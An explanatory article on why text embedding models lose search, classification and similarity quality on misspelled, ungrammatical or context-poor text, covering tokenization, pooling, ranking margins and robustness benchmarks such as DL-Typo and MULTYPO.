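# How text embedding models degrade on misspelled, ungrammatical and unfamiliar text, and whether rewriting by a language model repairs it

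## Text embeddings, their uses and the kinds of noisy input

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network called an embedding model produces it. The vector has the same length whether the text is three words or three pages, and the model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are near one another. Software can then search, sort and compare texts by measuring the distances between their vectors. Web search engines, chatbots that look up documents before answering, and tools that group customer complaints by subject all use embeddings.

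Embedding models learn mostly from clean text, with correct spelling, ordinary grammar and familiar words. People often type noisy text, with misspellings, grammatical errors, unfamiliar terms or too little context. *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* (Hagen, Scells and Potthast, 2024) attributes such models' trouble with misspelled queries to this mismatch and to the loss of information about individual letters when a model splits text into pieces.

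### From text to vector

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model from Google processes text. A tokenizer first splits the text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's starting vector of 512 numbers in a table. These vectors pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" in "river bank" ends up with a different vector from "bank" in "bank loan".

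At this point there is still one vector per token. Pooling combines them into a single vector for the whole text, and EmbeddingGemma 2 averages them to do this. A last step converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1.

Other models pool by keeping only one token's vector. Many models based on BERT, a network that Google published in 2018, use the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, which is trained to summarize the rest. Models based on large language models often use the last token's vector, because in a language model built to write text, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole input.

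The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In NVIDIA's (2026) example for its Nemotron 3 Embed model, the query "How can someone reduce exposure to pollen during allergy season?" scores 0.80 against a passage of advice on pollen, 0.11 against a passage on eczema, and about zero against two snippets of Python code. Such scores are hard to compare between models. Hagen and colleagues explain that many models place their vectors in a small part of the space, where even unrelated texts can score well above zero.

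The model acquires this arrangement through contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query q with a text p that answers it, and sets them against other texts n that do not. In its basic form the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, n)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong texts and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The loss falls as q moves towards p and away from every n. Nothing in the formula draws a misspelled query towards its correctly spelled twin, unless misspelled text turns up among the training pairs.

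### Two families of model

BERT and its descendants are encoder-only models, which developers built to represent text and in which every token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it. They are small by current standards, typically with a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or fewer. To build the newer family, developers take a large language model that writes text, remove the part that predicts the next word, add pooling and continue with contrastive training. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes these newer models as increasingly replacing the BERT type in search.

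The families are no longer clearly distinct. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Embed both began as text-generating models, but their developers changed the attention to work in both directions. Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1 keeps a text-generating architecture and uses last-token pooling.

Developers compare embedding models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tasks with several leaderboards. The multilingual leaderboard grew out of *MMTEB*, a collaborative effort that gathered more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, and now uses 131 of those tasks. Microsoft (2026) announced that the largest Harrier model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on it in April 2026. *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, reports that the model was still first on 14 October, with a mean score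 of 74.27. The next three models were also built on large language models. On the English leaderboard that day, ingot-8b-r3, whose weights are not public, ranked first, and the openly available Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked fifth. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron family had the best results on RTEB, a separate leaderboard for search alone, on 30 November 2026.

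These rankings change quickly. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was first on the multilingual board in June 2025, but by October a different NVIDIA model, described in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025), had taken the lead. Li and colleagues argue that scores on standard test sets often don't reflect how reliable a model is in open use. In their own tests, the newer family was more robust to misspellings than the BERT type. Most earlier robustness research used BERT-type models, so its measurements of the damage from noise may not apply to the current leaders.

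Researchers still develop small encoders because they take little compute to run. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports a score of 50.4 on the English leaderboard for a multilingual encoder with about 61 million parameters, after one short round of embedding training. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 75.23 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### What people use the vectors for

Dense retrieval finds documents by comparing vectors. The operator runs every document through the embedding model in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the model embeds only the query, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Lexical retrieval, the older alternative, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and its standard method is BM25. It misses documents that express the same idea in other words, and a misspelled word matches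 nothing unless a document contains the same misspelling.

In classification, a developer embeds a set of texts with known labels, such as complaints sorted by department, and fits a simple classifier to the vectors without changing the embedding model. A common choice is logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary through the space. A misspelling changes the predicted label only if it moves a text's vector across the boundary, so texts far from the boundary can tolerate larger shifts. Search is more sensitive because thousands of documents may lie at nearly the same distance from a query, and a small shift can reorder them.

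People also use the vectors to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, for instance to find duplicate questions on a help forum. Some tests compare the cosine scores with people's ratings of how similar the texts are. Others require a yes-or-no answer, which needs a cut-off score. Together with retrieval and classification, these similarity tests account for 30 of the 41 datasets in the English MTEB, according to the list in *Steering beyond Language* (2026). Most of the rest test clustering.

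Each use has its own measures. Classification mostly uses accuracy, and graded similarity uses the correlation with human ratings. For retrieval three measures recur:

- Recall at k is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results.
- nDCG@10 adds up the relevance grades of the first ten results, dividing the grade at rank i by log₂(i + 1), and then divides the total by the best total that any ordering could reach, which gives a score from 0 to 1.
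- Average precision takes, at the rank of each relevant document, the share of results up to that point that are relevant, and averages those shares over all the relevant documents.

The choice of metric affects how bad a misspelling looks. Suppose a query has one relevant document, and a typing error moves it from first place to fourth. Recall@10 stays at 1, but nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.43 and average precision falls from 1 to 0.25. Average precision is also used for yes-or-no similarity tests, which rank pairs of texts by cosine score instead of ranking documents.

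### Four kinds of fault

A misspelling changes the letters of a word, though Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of the term. In one test query that Hagen and colleagues used, "medical" becomes "mdeical". The patient-forum posts in *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* contain typing slips such as "docotor" and guesses from sound such as "byopsi". Some writers misspell on purpose, to stress a word or to get past a filter with "cl0sed". Other errors produce a real word, so a dictionary lookup cannot catch them. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, gives the example of "decease" for "disease". For an embedding model, the difficulty begins at the tokenizer, and BERT's keeps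 "weird" whole but breaks "wierd" into three fragments.

A grammatical error leaves the words intact but breaks the rules for combining them, as in "What is durable medical equipment consist of", a query from the standard search query set TREC DL 2019. Hagen and colleagues treat this query as the correct original of its misspelled versions. The "clean" text in an experiment therefore sometimes contains errors too, so when a study reports how much of the clean score a repair has restored, that score may not come from error-free text.

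A new term is a word or name that was absent or rare in the model's training data, even if it is spelled correctly. One of Joshi's test questions asks how voxelotor affected a patient. Voxelotor is a sickle-cell drug that the US regulator approved in 2019, a year after BERT appeared. A tokenizer can always split such a name into known pieces, but the pieces give little or no information about what the drug does.

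Missing context means that the text leaves out something a reader needs. "She resigned two weeks later" is correct English with familiar words, but a reader who sees it without the rest of the article can't tell who resigned. Joshi simulated missing context by deleting words, which turned "overall quality of life" into "overall quality of". Across 72 combinations of model, task, error type and severity, there were four catastrophic failures, all caused by deleted words rather than typing errors or sound-alike words. Joshi tested language models on classification and question answering, so this is only indirect evidence about embeddings, but it suggests that misspelling may not be the most damaging fault even though it is the most visible.

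The faults need different repairs. Someone who knows the language can usually fix spelling and grammar from the text alone, and a rewrite that does only this is a correction. Resolving an unfamiliar drug name or a missing subject requires information from outside the text. A rewrite that adds words, facts or even a guessed answer is an expansion. Its additions may be wrong, a risk that correction largely avoids.

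### Noise in queries and noise in documents

Stored documents have their own errors. Scanning software misreads letters, forum users write carelessly and doctors type notes in a hurry. *The Revival of the Notes Field* found that most of the frequent misspellings in Italian patient histories from endocrinology and rheumatology were in medical jargon. There were about twelve misspellings of "prednisone", a common steroid, for every hundred correct spellings, compared with less than one for the everyday word "terapia". Searches often depend on these specialist words.

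The owner of a collection can repair its documents once, before indexing, using a slow and expensive model if necessary, and has time to check a sample of the results by hand and undo bad corrections. With queries, the system has to make the repair while the user waits, which adds a cost to every search, and it uses the result without anyone checking it. Queries are also short, so a damaged word may be the only one that identifies the subject. Classification and similarity tasks may run in advance or on each text as it arrives. For example, a company may label an archive overnight or route each complaint as it comes in.

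Estimates of how often queries contain errors are old. Hagen and colleagues write that up to 26% of queries have typos, citing *Mining longitudinal web queries* by Wang, Berry and Yang (2003). That paper analysed 541,920 queries to a single academic website between May 1997 and May 2001, so it is weak evidence about web search in general. For health searches, Joshi gives a figure of roughly 14%, from a 2004 article by Crowell and colleagues on spelling suggestions for medical queries. Both estimates predate the smartphone. Touch keyboards have probably added errors since, while autocorrect and search suggestions have removed some, and the net effect is unknown.

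A new count of misspelled queries would also need a reliable way to detect errors. *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries*, which compared searches from computers with searches from phones and tablets, checked each word against a dictionary of 275,270 entries. This kind of check misses "decease" typed for "disease" and flags a new drug name as an error. Short queries are more common than misspelled ones. About 70% of information-seeking web queries are strings of keywords instead of full questions, according to a 2015 study by White and colleagues that Hagen and colleagues cite. Many keyword queries leave the user's intention unclear.

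If roughly 14% to 26% of queries contain a typing error, an experiment that misspells every query measures the loss on the affected searches but overstates the average loss across all searches. For example, a search engine that loses a fifth of its score on misspelled queries, and receives one such query in five, loses about 4% on average. That average understates the loss for someone who cannot spell the name of the disease they are searching for.

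To reduce that loss, a developer can repair the text before embedding it. This works with any embedding model, including one available only as a paid service, and large language models can attempt all four kinds of repair. But repair adds time to every live query and can damage text that was fine. Sperduti and Moreo note that "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form, and warn that normalising a text can erase dialect that carried information. The developer can instead train the embedding model on noisy text, which adds little or no time to each search. This requires access to the model's weights and usually re-embedding the whole index, and Hagen and colleagues found that training on one kind of query variation may make a model worse at others. Does repairing the text or training the model work better, and for which faults?

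## Why a misspelling changes a text's vector

The damage begins in the tokenizer, before the neural network runs. BERT's tokenizer works through a word from left to right, always taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits. It keeps "weird" whole because that word is in the vocabulary, but Hagen and colleagues report that it splits "wierd" into "wi", "##er" and "##d", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The longest entry that matches the beginning of "wierd" is "wi". The tokenizer then takes "##er" from the remaining "erd", which leaves "##d".

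The misspelling "wierd" only swaps two letters of "weird", but the two spellings have no token in common. The network looks up a starting vector for each token, and training shaped that vector on every text in which the token occurred. Of the tokens in "wierd", "wi" begins many names and rare words, and "##er" and "##d" end many more, so the three vectors carry traces of meanings unrelated to strangeness. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, identified BERT's tokenization as the root cause of BERT-based search models' trouble with typos.

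Some errors do much less harm. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, give the example of "robustness", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust" and "##ness". The misspelling "robustnessd" produces the same two pieces plus "##d", so most of the meaning is preserved. An error near the start of a word can do more harm, because it can change every piece that follows.

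A model does better with bad fragments of a misspelled word than with none. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) replaced BERT's tokenizer with one that splits only at spaces, so a misspelling such as "natuee" for "nature" became a single "unknown" token. Performance on noisy text fell further than with the original tokenizer. Performance also fell with a tokenizer that cuts words into strings of up to six letters, but BERT had never learned to use those strings, so this result is weak evidence against letter-based tokenizers in general.

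Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much errors disturb the token sequence by counting the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. Across five tokenizers, changing a single character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. Wrong letters scattered over many words disturbed the sequence more than the same number concentrated in a few.

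How much a misspelling changes a text's vector depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, so models with different tokenizers should react differently to the same misspellings. Tao and colleagues tested nine embedding models on text with character errors and found that the standard deviation of their scores was 14.2% of the mean. Within two groups of models that shared a tokenizer, it was 5.6% and 8.6%. These groups are small, and their members have other features in common, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the tokenizer is responsible. A better test compared four networks trained in the same way, one of which reads single characters and three of which read subword tokens. When one character in ten was replaced at random, the character-based network kept 70% of its sentence-similarity score on clean text, and the other three kept 49% to 55%.

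### Rebuilding the word from its pieces and its neighbours

Tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words, so a transformer routinely has to put words back together, which researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons (single units inside a network) that respond to "Libertarian" when it is split into "Libert" and "arian". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes two broad stages, in which attention first gathers the pieces of the word at the position of its last piece. Feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, then retrieve a representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that this can also work for misspelled words, with the vector of the last piece coming to resemble that of the intended word.

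In "wierd", the vector at "##d" can therefore draw on "wi" and "##er". If those three pieces appeared together often enough in training, in places where "weird" would normally stand, the network may have learned to treat them as the same word. This is fairly likely for "wierd", which is a common mistake, but very unlikely for a random slip such as "wsird", where the network has to depend on the surrounding words. In "the film was so wsird that we left", those words suggest an adjective, probably a negative one.

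Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how much the surrounding words reveal about a word. They looked for English words that are identical if you ignore the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, have such a match. They then hid these words in about 2.55 million sentences, and BERT rated the correct candidate as more likely 96.6% of the time.

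This is an upper limit on what context can do, because BERT had to choose from a very short list of candidates, usually two, and the rest of the sentence was clean. An ordinary misspelled query comes with no candidates and no signal that a word is wrong, so the network processes "wi", "##er" and "##d" as it would any other tokens. Attention also runs in both directions, so an error that the network fails to repair can spread from the fragments to the vectors of the correct words around them.

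Pooling then carries any remaining damage into the text's vector. In a model that averages its token vectors, splitting a word also gives it more weight. In a six-word query with one token per word, each word contributes a sixth of the average, or 17%. If a misspelling splits one word into three pieces, the query has eight tokens and the misspelled word contributes three eighths, or 38%. Models that keep only the vector of a special marker don't weight words by their number of pieces in this way, but the marker gets its content from the same tokens through attention. Among the BERT-based models that Tao and colleagues tested, both kinds lost quality at similar rates as character errors increased. The models also differed in size and training, so this doesn't settle which kind of pooling is safer.

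### How larger models recognise damaged words

Large language models handle misspelled text very well, and in 2025 several research groups examined their internal workings to find out how. All of these groups studied models that generate text, and none studied embedding models. The findings may still apply to the many current embedding models that were built from such language models, but nobody has shown that the same mechanisms remain after the conversion.

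Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, separated the effect of splitting words from the effect of wrong letters by giving models correctly spelled school mathematics problems with every character forced to be its own token. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, solved 95.6% of the problems under normal tokenization and 93.0% when they were split into characters. The smallest model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. A large enough model can apparently assemble words from single letters, so splitting words into many tokens is mainly a problem for small models, which include most of the encoders that companies use for search.

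An embedding model may lack some of this skill. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every letter, one model often began its answer by writing out a clean version of the problem, and it was right more often when it did. An embedding model doesn't write anything before it produces its vector, so any repair has to happen inside its layers. The researchers hypothesize that language models also repair text internally, citing attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) that focus mostly on the real characters.

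Two other studies seem to disagree about whether context helps. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words ("relationship" became "relatinioshp", for example) and gave the sentences to three Llama models. At each layer, they compared the vector of the scrambled word's last piece with the vector of the original word. The two vectors started out unrelated, however mild the scrambling, and grew more alike from layer to layer. They ended up matching almost perfectly when only a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Replacing the rest of the sentence with blanks made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognised the words from their letters. Certain attention heads concentrated on the pieces of the scrambled word, and more of them became active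 as the scrambling got worse.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They had models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition ("a youneg swan"). They looked for neurons that were more active on the misspelled text than on the correct text. They also used correct text split into the same number of tokens as a control, to exclude neurons that merely react to extra tokens. In all the models, many of the resulting "typo neurons" were in the middle layers, where other research places the processing of wider context. The typo heads also spread their attention broadly instead of focusing on particular tokens.

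The two tests differ enough for both results to hold. Wei and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters and kept the first and last letters in place, so the letters alone nearly always identified the word. Llama models also attend only to earlier tokens, so they could not use the text after the scrambled word. An embedding model with attention in both directions might gain more from context.

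The evidence that some neurons are dedicated to handling typos is weak. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off these "typo neurons" in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons did no harm. But accuracy on correct definitions fell at least as much, from 100% to 84%. These neurons seem to do general processing of word forms and grammar, which misspelled text needs more of. The method also cannot distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error has disturbed. The evidence for attention heads dedicated to typos is even weaker, because removing random heads from the two larger Gemma models did more harm than removing the typo heads.

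Studies repeatedly find that larger models cope better with misspellings. With one typing error, the three Gemma 2 models scored 86%, 93% and 95%, from smallest to largest. Li and colleagues saw the same trend in actual embedding models, with the largest Qwen3 model generally degrading less on misspelled text than the smallest. They suggest that training on huge amounts of untidy web text may explain why some newer models resist misspellings, though they can't confirm this from their data.

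### Why short queries and informative words suffer most

Because pooling averages over all the tokens, a misspelling tends to change the vector of a long text less than that of a short one. In the six-word query above, a word broken into three pieces made up 38% of the average. In an 18-word query it would make up 15%, and the other 17 words would also give the network more context for recovering the broken word. But extra words help only if they are clean. When Zhuo and colleagues put noise characters throughout the input, adding irrelevant background text to the problems made the results much worse.

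There is little direct evidence on how query length affects the harm from misspellings. Hagen and colleagues found that misspellings did less harm on ANTIQUE, a set of questions from a community forum, than on TREC DL 2019, and they cite earlier researchers who attributed this to the shorter queries in TREC DL 2019. But they warn that the scores aren't comparable, because the two collections have different documents and relevance judgements. Li and colleagues observed that rephrasing a query reduced performance by about 3% on a dataset with 17.6 words per query and by 13% to 20% on one with 6.0. This is consistent with misspellings doing more harm to shorter queries, though it concerns rephrasing and not spelling.

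Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas provide better evidence about which words matter. They trained a BERT-based search model and tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real queries from Bing. They added artificial typos to the queries in three ways and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth place. The final score is the average over all queries, here multiplied by 100.

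| Where the errors fall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| No errors | 28.11 |
| Any word | 15.11 |
| Any word except common ones such as "the" or "was" | 11.83 |
| Phrases that also occur in the relevant passage | 10.51 |

The phrases in the last row are mostly names of people, places and things. The order was the same on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries. Results also got steadily worse as the misspelled word became rarer in the training data.

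Rare words are vulnerable because they carry most of what distinguishes one query from another and are hard to infer from the words around them. In "Where was president Lincoln born?", an example from the paper, a reader could fill in "was" at once if it were smudged. If "Lincoln" were smudged, the context would show only that the missing word is a president's name, which leaves dozens of candidates, and the search depends on which president it is.

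Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured a word's importance by its inverse document frequency, the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "was" occurs in half of all documents and "Lincoln" in one of every ten thousand, their values are 0.7 and 9.2, so "Lincoln" counts about thirteen times as much. They divided each value by the sum of the values for all words in the query, and then tried deleting the misspelled word. This worked very well for unimportant words, but for important ones it was worse than leaving the misspelling in, because fragments such as "robust" and "##ness" still hold part of the meaning.

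By a rough estimate from Tao and colleagues' figures, a garbled word lowers an embedding model's score on sentence similarity about as much, on average, as a missing word does. Their nine models kept 51% to 63% of their clean score when one character in ten was replaced, and 87% to 89% when one word in ten was deleted. But replacing one character in ten puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). In the same tests, when a fraction ε of the words was deleted, the share of the score that remained closely followed the curve e^(−1.5ε). For ε = 0.41, that gives 54%, which is within the range measured for replaced characters. The letter errors in this test were random, and many real misspellings are milder.

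### How a small shift changes a ranking

A misspelled query usually gets a vector close to that of the correct one, but the small difference can still change the search ranking. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the query points at 0 degrees, document A at 30 degrees and document B at −35 degrees. The query's cosine similarity is 0.866 with A and 0.819 with B, so A ranks first. If a misspelling turns the query by −5 degrees, its cosine similarity to the original query is 0.996, which would count as practically identical on most scales. But A is now 35 degrees away and B only 30, so B ranks first.

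The general rule follows from a line of algebra. Let q, a and b be the vectors of the query and the two documents, each of length 1. Document A leads by the margin

m = q · a − q · b = q · (a − b)

If the misspelling adds a shift δ to the query, the lead becomes m + δ · (a − b). The order therefore flips when

δ · (b − a) > m

The ranking flips when the dot product of the shift and the difference between the two document vectors exceeds the original margin. In the example, the dot product is 0.094, twice the margin of 0.047. A turn of just over 2.5 degrees would have been enough.

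The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a random shift is usually nearly perpendicular to the line between any two given documents. With 768 dimensions, a random shift as long as the one in the example would typically change a document's score by about 0.003. But a misspelling doesn't shift the query in a random direction. If it makes the word "Lincoln" unrecognizable, the query moves along the direction that separates pages about Lincoln from pages about other presidents.

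In a large collection, a score change of just 0.003 can alter the ranking. If a thousand documents have scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, neighbours in the ranking are 0.0001 apart, and a document whose score changes by 0.003 moves past thirty others. The top of the list is the least stable part. In the MS MARCO test with errors in any word, mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the first ten places, fell by 46%, while the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first thousand results fell by 21%. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that search images by text. After small changes to a query, the old and new result lists had more in common the further down they went.

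The distance a misspelling moves a vector does not reliably predict how much search quality falls. Hagen and colleagues found that misspellings moved the vectors of CharacterBERT, a model that builds its word vectors from letters, less than those of E5-Mistral, a much larger model that began as a language model. E5-Mistral's vectors moved a long way on some queries, yet the two models' rankings were about equally stable.

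The spacing of the document vectors also matters. Across seven search models, Li and colleagues found that those with the most tightly packed document vectors lost the most performance to misspellings, with a correlation of about 0.91 on MS MARCO. They then trained a model to spread its vectors out. This cut the average cosine similarity between documents from 0.80 to 0.14 on one dataset, but did not consistently make the model more resistant to altered queries. Given the margin condition, one possible reason is that training also moved queries and their misspelled versions apart by the same factor, which would leave the shift as large relative to the margin as before. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) addresses both the shift and the spacing by training a model to move a misspelled query towards its correct form and away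 from the other queries around it.

Classification tolerates larger turns when the classes lie far apart. If two classes are centred at 0 and 90 degrees, with the boundary at 45, a text at 10 degrees would have to turn by 35 degrees to change its label, so the 5-degree turn that reordered the search results would not change it. That turn could still change the label of a text at 43 degrees. Small turns can also change labels when the classes differ only in detail, such as two neighbouring medical diagnoses.

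Coarse decisions can tolerate heavily corrupted text. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) tested classifiers that choose which of several language models should answer a question. With 30% character corruption, those based on sentence embeddings lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. The task tolerates some wrong choices because several models may answer the same question correctly. A classifier that used simple text patterns instead of embeddings lost 1.4 points.

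## How robustness to noisy text is tested and scored

Researchers test how well an embedding model handles noise by scoring it on clean and noisy versions of the same texts. For search, they usually start with an existing test set such as MS MARCO, which lists the relevant passages for each query, and use a program to misspell the queries. The same passages remain relevant because a typing error doesn't change what the user was looking for, so one program can produce thousands of test cases with almost no extra work. How closely the errors resemble real ones depends on the program.

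### Artificial misspellings

Most programs that generate misspellings insert, delete or substitute a random letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, as when "information" becomes "infromation". Some substitute only letters from nearby keys, as when "committee" becomes "comnittee" in an example from Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas. Their program also uses a dictionary of common misspellings, such as "comittee". Such a dictionary supplies errors that people have actually made, but only for the words it contains.

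Zhuang and Zuccon put exactly one error into each query. Their program picked a word at random, skipping very short words and stopwords (common words such as "the"). They ran it ten times on each query and averaged the scores, so that the results would depend less on which word it picked. In about 77% of the MS MARCO queries, the single error changed two or three tokens, and a clean query had only about seven.

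Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas instead gave every word a 20% chance of an error. That averages 1.2 errors in a six-word query, the typical length in MS MARCO. But if errors are assigned to each word independently, 26% of six-word queries (0.8⁶) get none. The average for "misspelled" queries would then include many clean ones and understate the harm done by actual errors.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present MULTYPO, a program designed to imitate human typing errors in 12 languages, using the keyboard layout of each. It replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key. It swaps two adjacent letters only if a ten-finger typist would type them with different hands, because such swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to the square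 root of its length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to be chosen as a 4-letter one. Within a word, the program places errors more often in later positions. It leaves numbers alone because altering them would change the task.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. MULTYPO had added the errors to half the sentences, and a program that ignored keyboard layout had added them to the other half. On average, English raters judged 10 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MULTYPO did significantly better in every language except Arabic. Some of the sentences had errors in 70% of their words, which may be why raters found a third of the English MULTYPO sentences unnatural.

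Language models also performed better on text with MULTYPO's errors than on text with the cruder ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data contained similar mistakes. If so, tests with purely random letters overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors, at least for models trained on large amounts of web text. The study tested 18 text-generating models but no embedding models.

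### Real misspelled queries

DL-Typo, which Zhuang and Zuccon built in 2022, contains 60 misspelled queries that people typed into AOL's search engine, each with a human correction. Zhuang and Zuccon ran both versions of each query through seven search models, collected the first ten passages each model returned and graded them from 0 to 3 for relevance. This gave about 64 graded passages per query, drawn from MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages.

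In these tests, real errors did more harm than artificial ones. *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary BERT-based search model had an nDCG@10 of 72.2 (out of 100) on the corrected DL-Typo queries and 28.3 on the misspelled ones, a loss of 61%. When Zhuang and Zuccon put artificial errors into the queries of TREC DL 2019 and TREC DL 2020, this type of model lost 51% and 49% of its score.

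This seems to contradict the finding that realistic errors are easier for models, but the two comparisons differ. MULTYPO's test used modern language models, whereas BERT was trained mostly on edited text. DL-Typo also uses different queries, which may be more sensitive to typos. And people probably misspell difficult and unusual words more often than a random program does, and searches tend to depend on those words.

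DL-Typo has only 60 queries, too few to settle the matter. If the scores of single queries have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average over 60 queries has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The mix of errors is also unnatural, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose 15 queries for each of four types of error, regardless of how common each type is. Even so, *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) used DL-Typo and ten artificially misspelled versions of MS MARCO, as the earlier work did.

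Companies that run search engines have far more data. Zhuang and colleagues also used a private set from a large commercial engine, with 31,719 test queries and an average of six real misspellings of each. An automatic spell-checker supplied the clean versions, and a passage counted as relevant if users had clicked on it. This method probably leaves out the worst cases. If a query was so garbled that the right page never appeared, users could not have clicked on it, and if the spell-checker could not fix a misspelling, it would never be matched with its correct form. Because those misspellings are missing, the set would overstate how well any repair that works like a spell-checker performs.

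### Altered queries with the same meaning

Misspelling is only one of the ways people phrase the same request differently. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) began with a collection of queries that crowd workers had written for 100 short descriptions of an information need. The researchers sorted pairs of these queries by how they differed and found five kinds of difference. They added misspelling as a sixth because the collection's makers had already corrected the spelling.

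Two of the six change what the query asks for. For the other four, Penha and colleagues assembled ten automatic methods:

- Misspelling swaps two neighbouring letters, substitutes a random character or substitutes one from a nearby key.
- "Naturality" turns a question into keywords, either by removing stopwords or with a language model trained to write titles.
- Reordering swaps two words.
- Paraphrasing translates the query into German and back, rewrites it with a language model, or replaces a word with a synonym from one of two sources.

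They applied all ten methods to 43 queries from TREC DL 2019 and 200 from ANTIQUE, which gave 2,430 variations. They accepted misspellings and reorderings automatically and rejected exact copies of the original. They judged the remaining 1,371 pairs by hand, checking that the meaning was the same and that the change was of the intended kind. Including those accepted automatically, 2,040 variations were valid. Replacing words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet was the least reliable method, with fewer than 38% of its results valid. It sometimes changed the meaning, for example by turning "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy".

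The automatic acceptance has a small flaw, because randomly changing a letter can produce another real word, as when "apple" becomes "apply" (an example from Zhuang and Zuccon). The new query arguably means something else, so no model should be expected to return the old results.

Hagen and colleagues reused this collection but always gave the original query to the first stage of the search, which fetches candidate documents for the second stage to put in order. Their scores therefore measure how well an embedding model orders documents that a clean query has already found. In a real search, a misspelled query might miss some of those documents. In Penha and colleagues' search, which used BM25 for the first stage and a neural model for the second, the average loss over all kinds of variation was about 20% when both stages received the altered query and 9% when only the second did.

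### Scoring the damage

The drop rate is the percentage of the clean score that a model loses on noisy text:

drop rate = (clean − noisy) / clean × 100%

The drop rate is the fall in score divided by the score on clean text, which makes test sets of different difficulty easier to compare. Li and colleagues use it with nDCG@10, and Zhuang and Zuccon use a version based on reciprocal rank. Across Penha and colleagues' seven ranking models, misspellings lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25 on TREC DL 2019 and 0.08 on ANTIQUE. The average clean scores were 0.57 and 0.27, so the drop rates were closer together, at about 44% and 30%.

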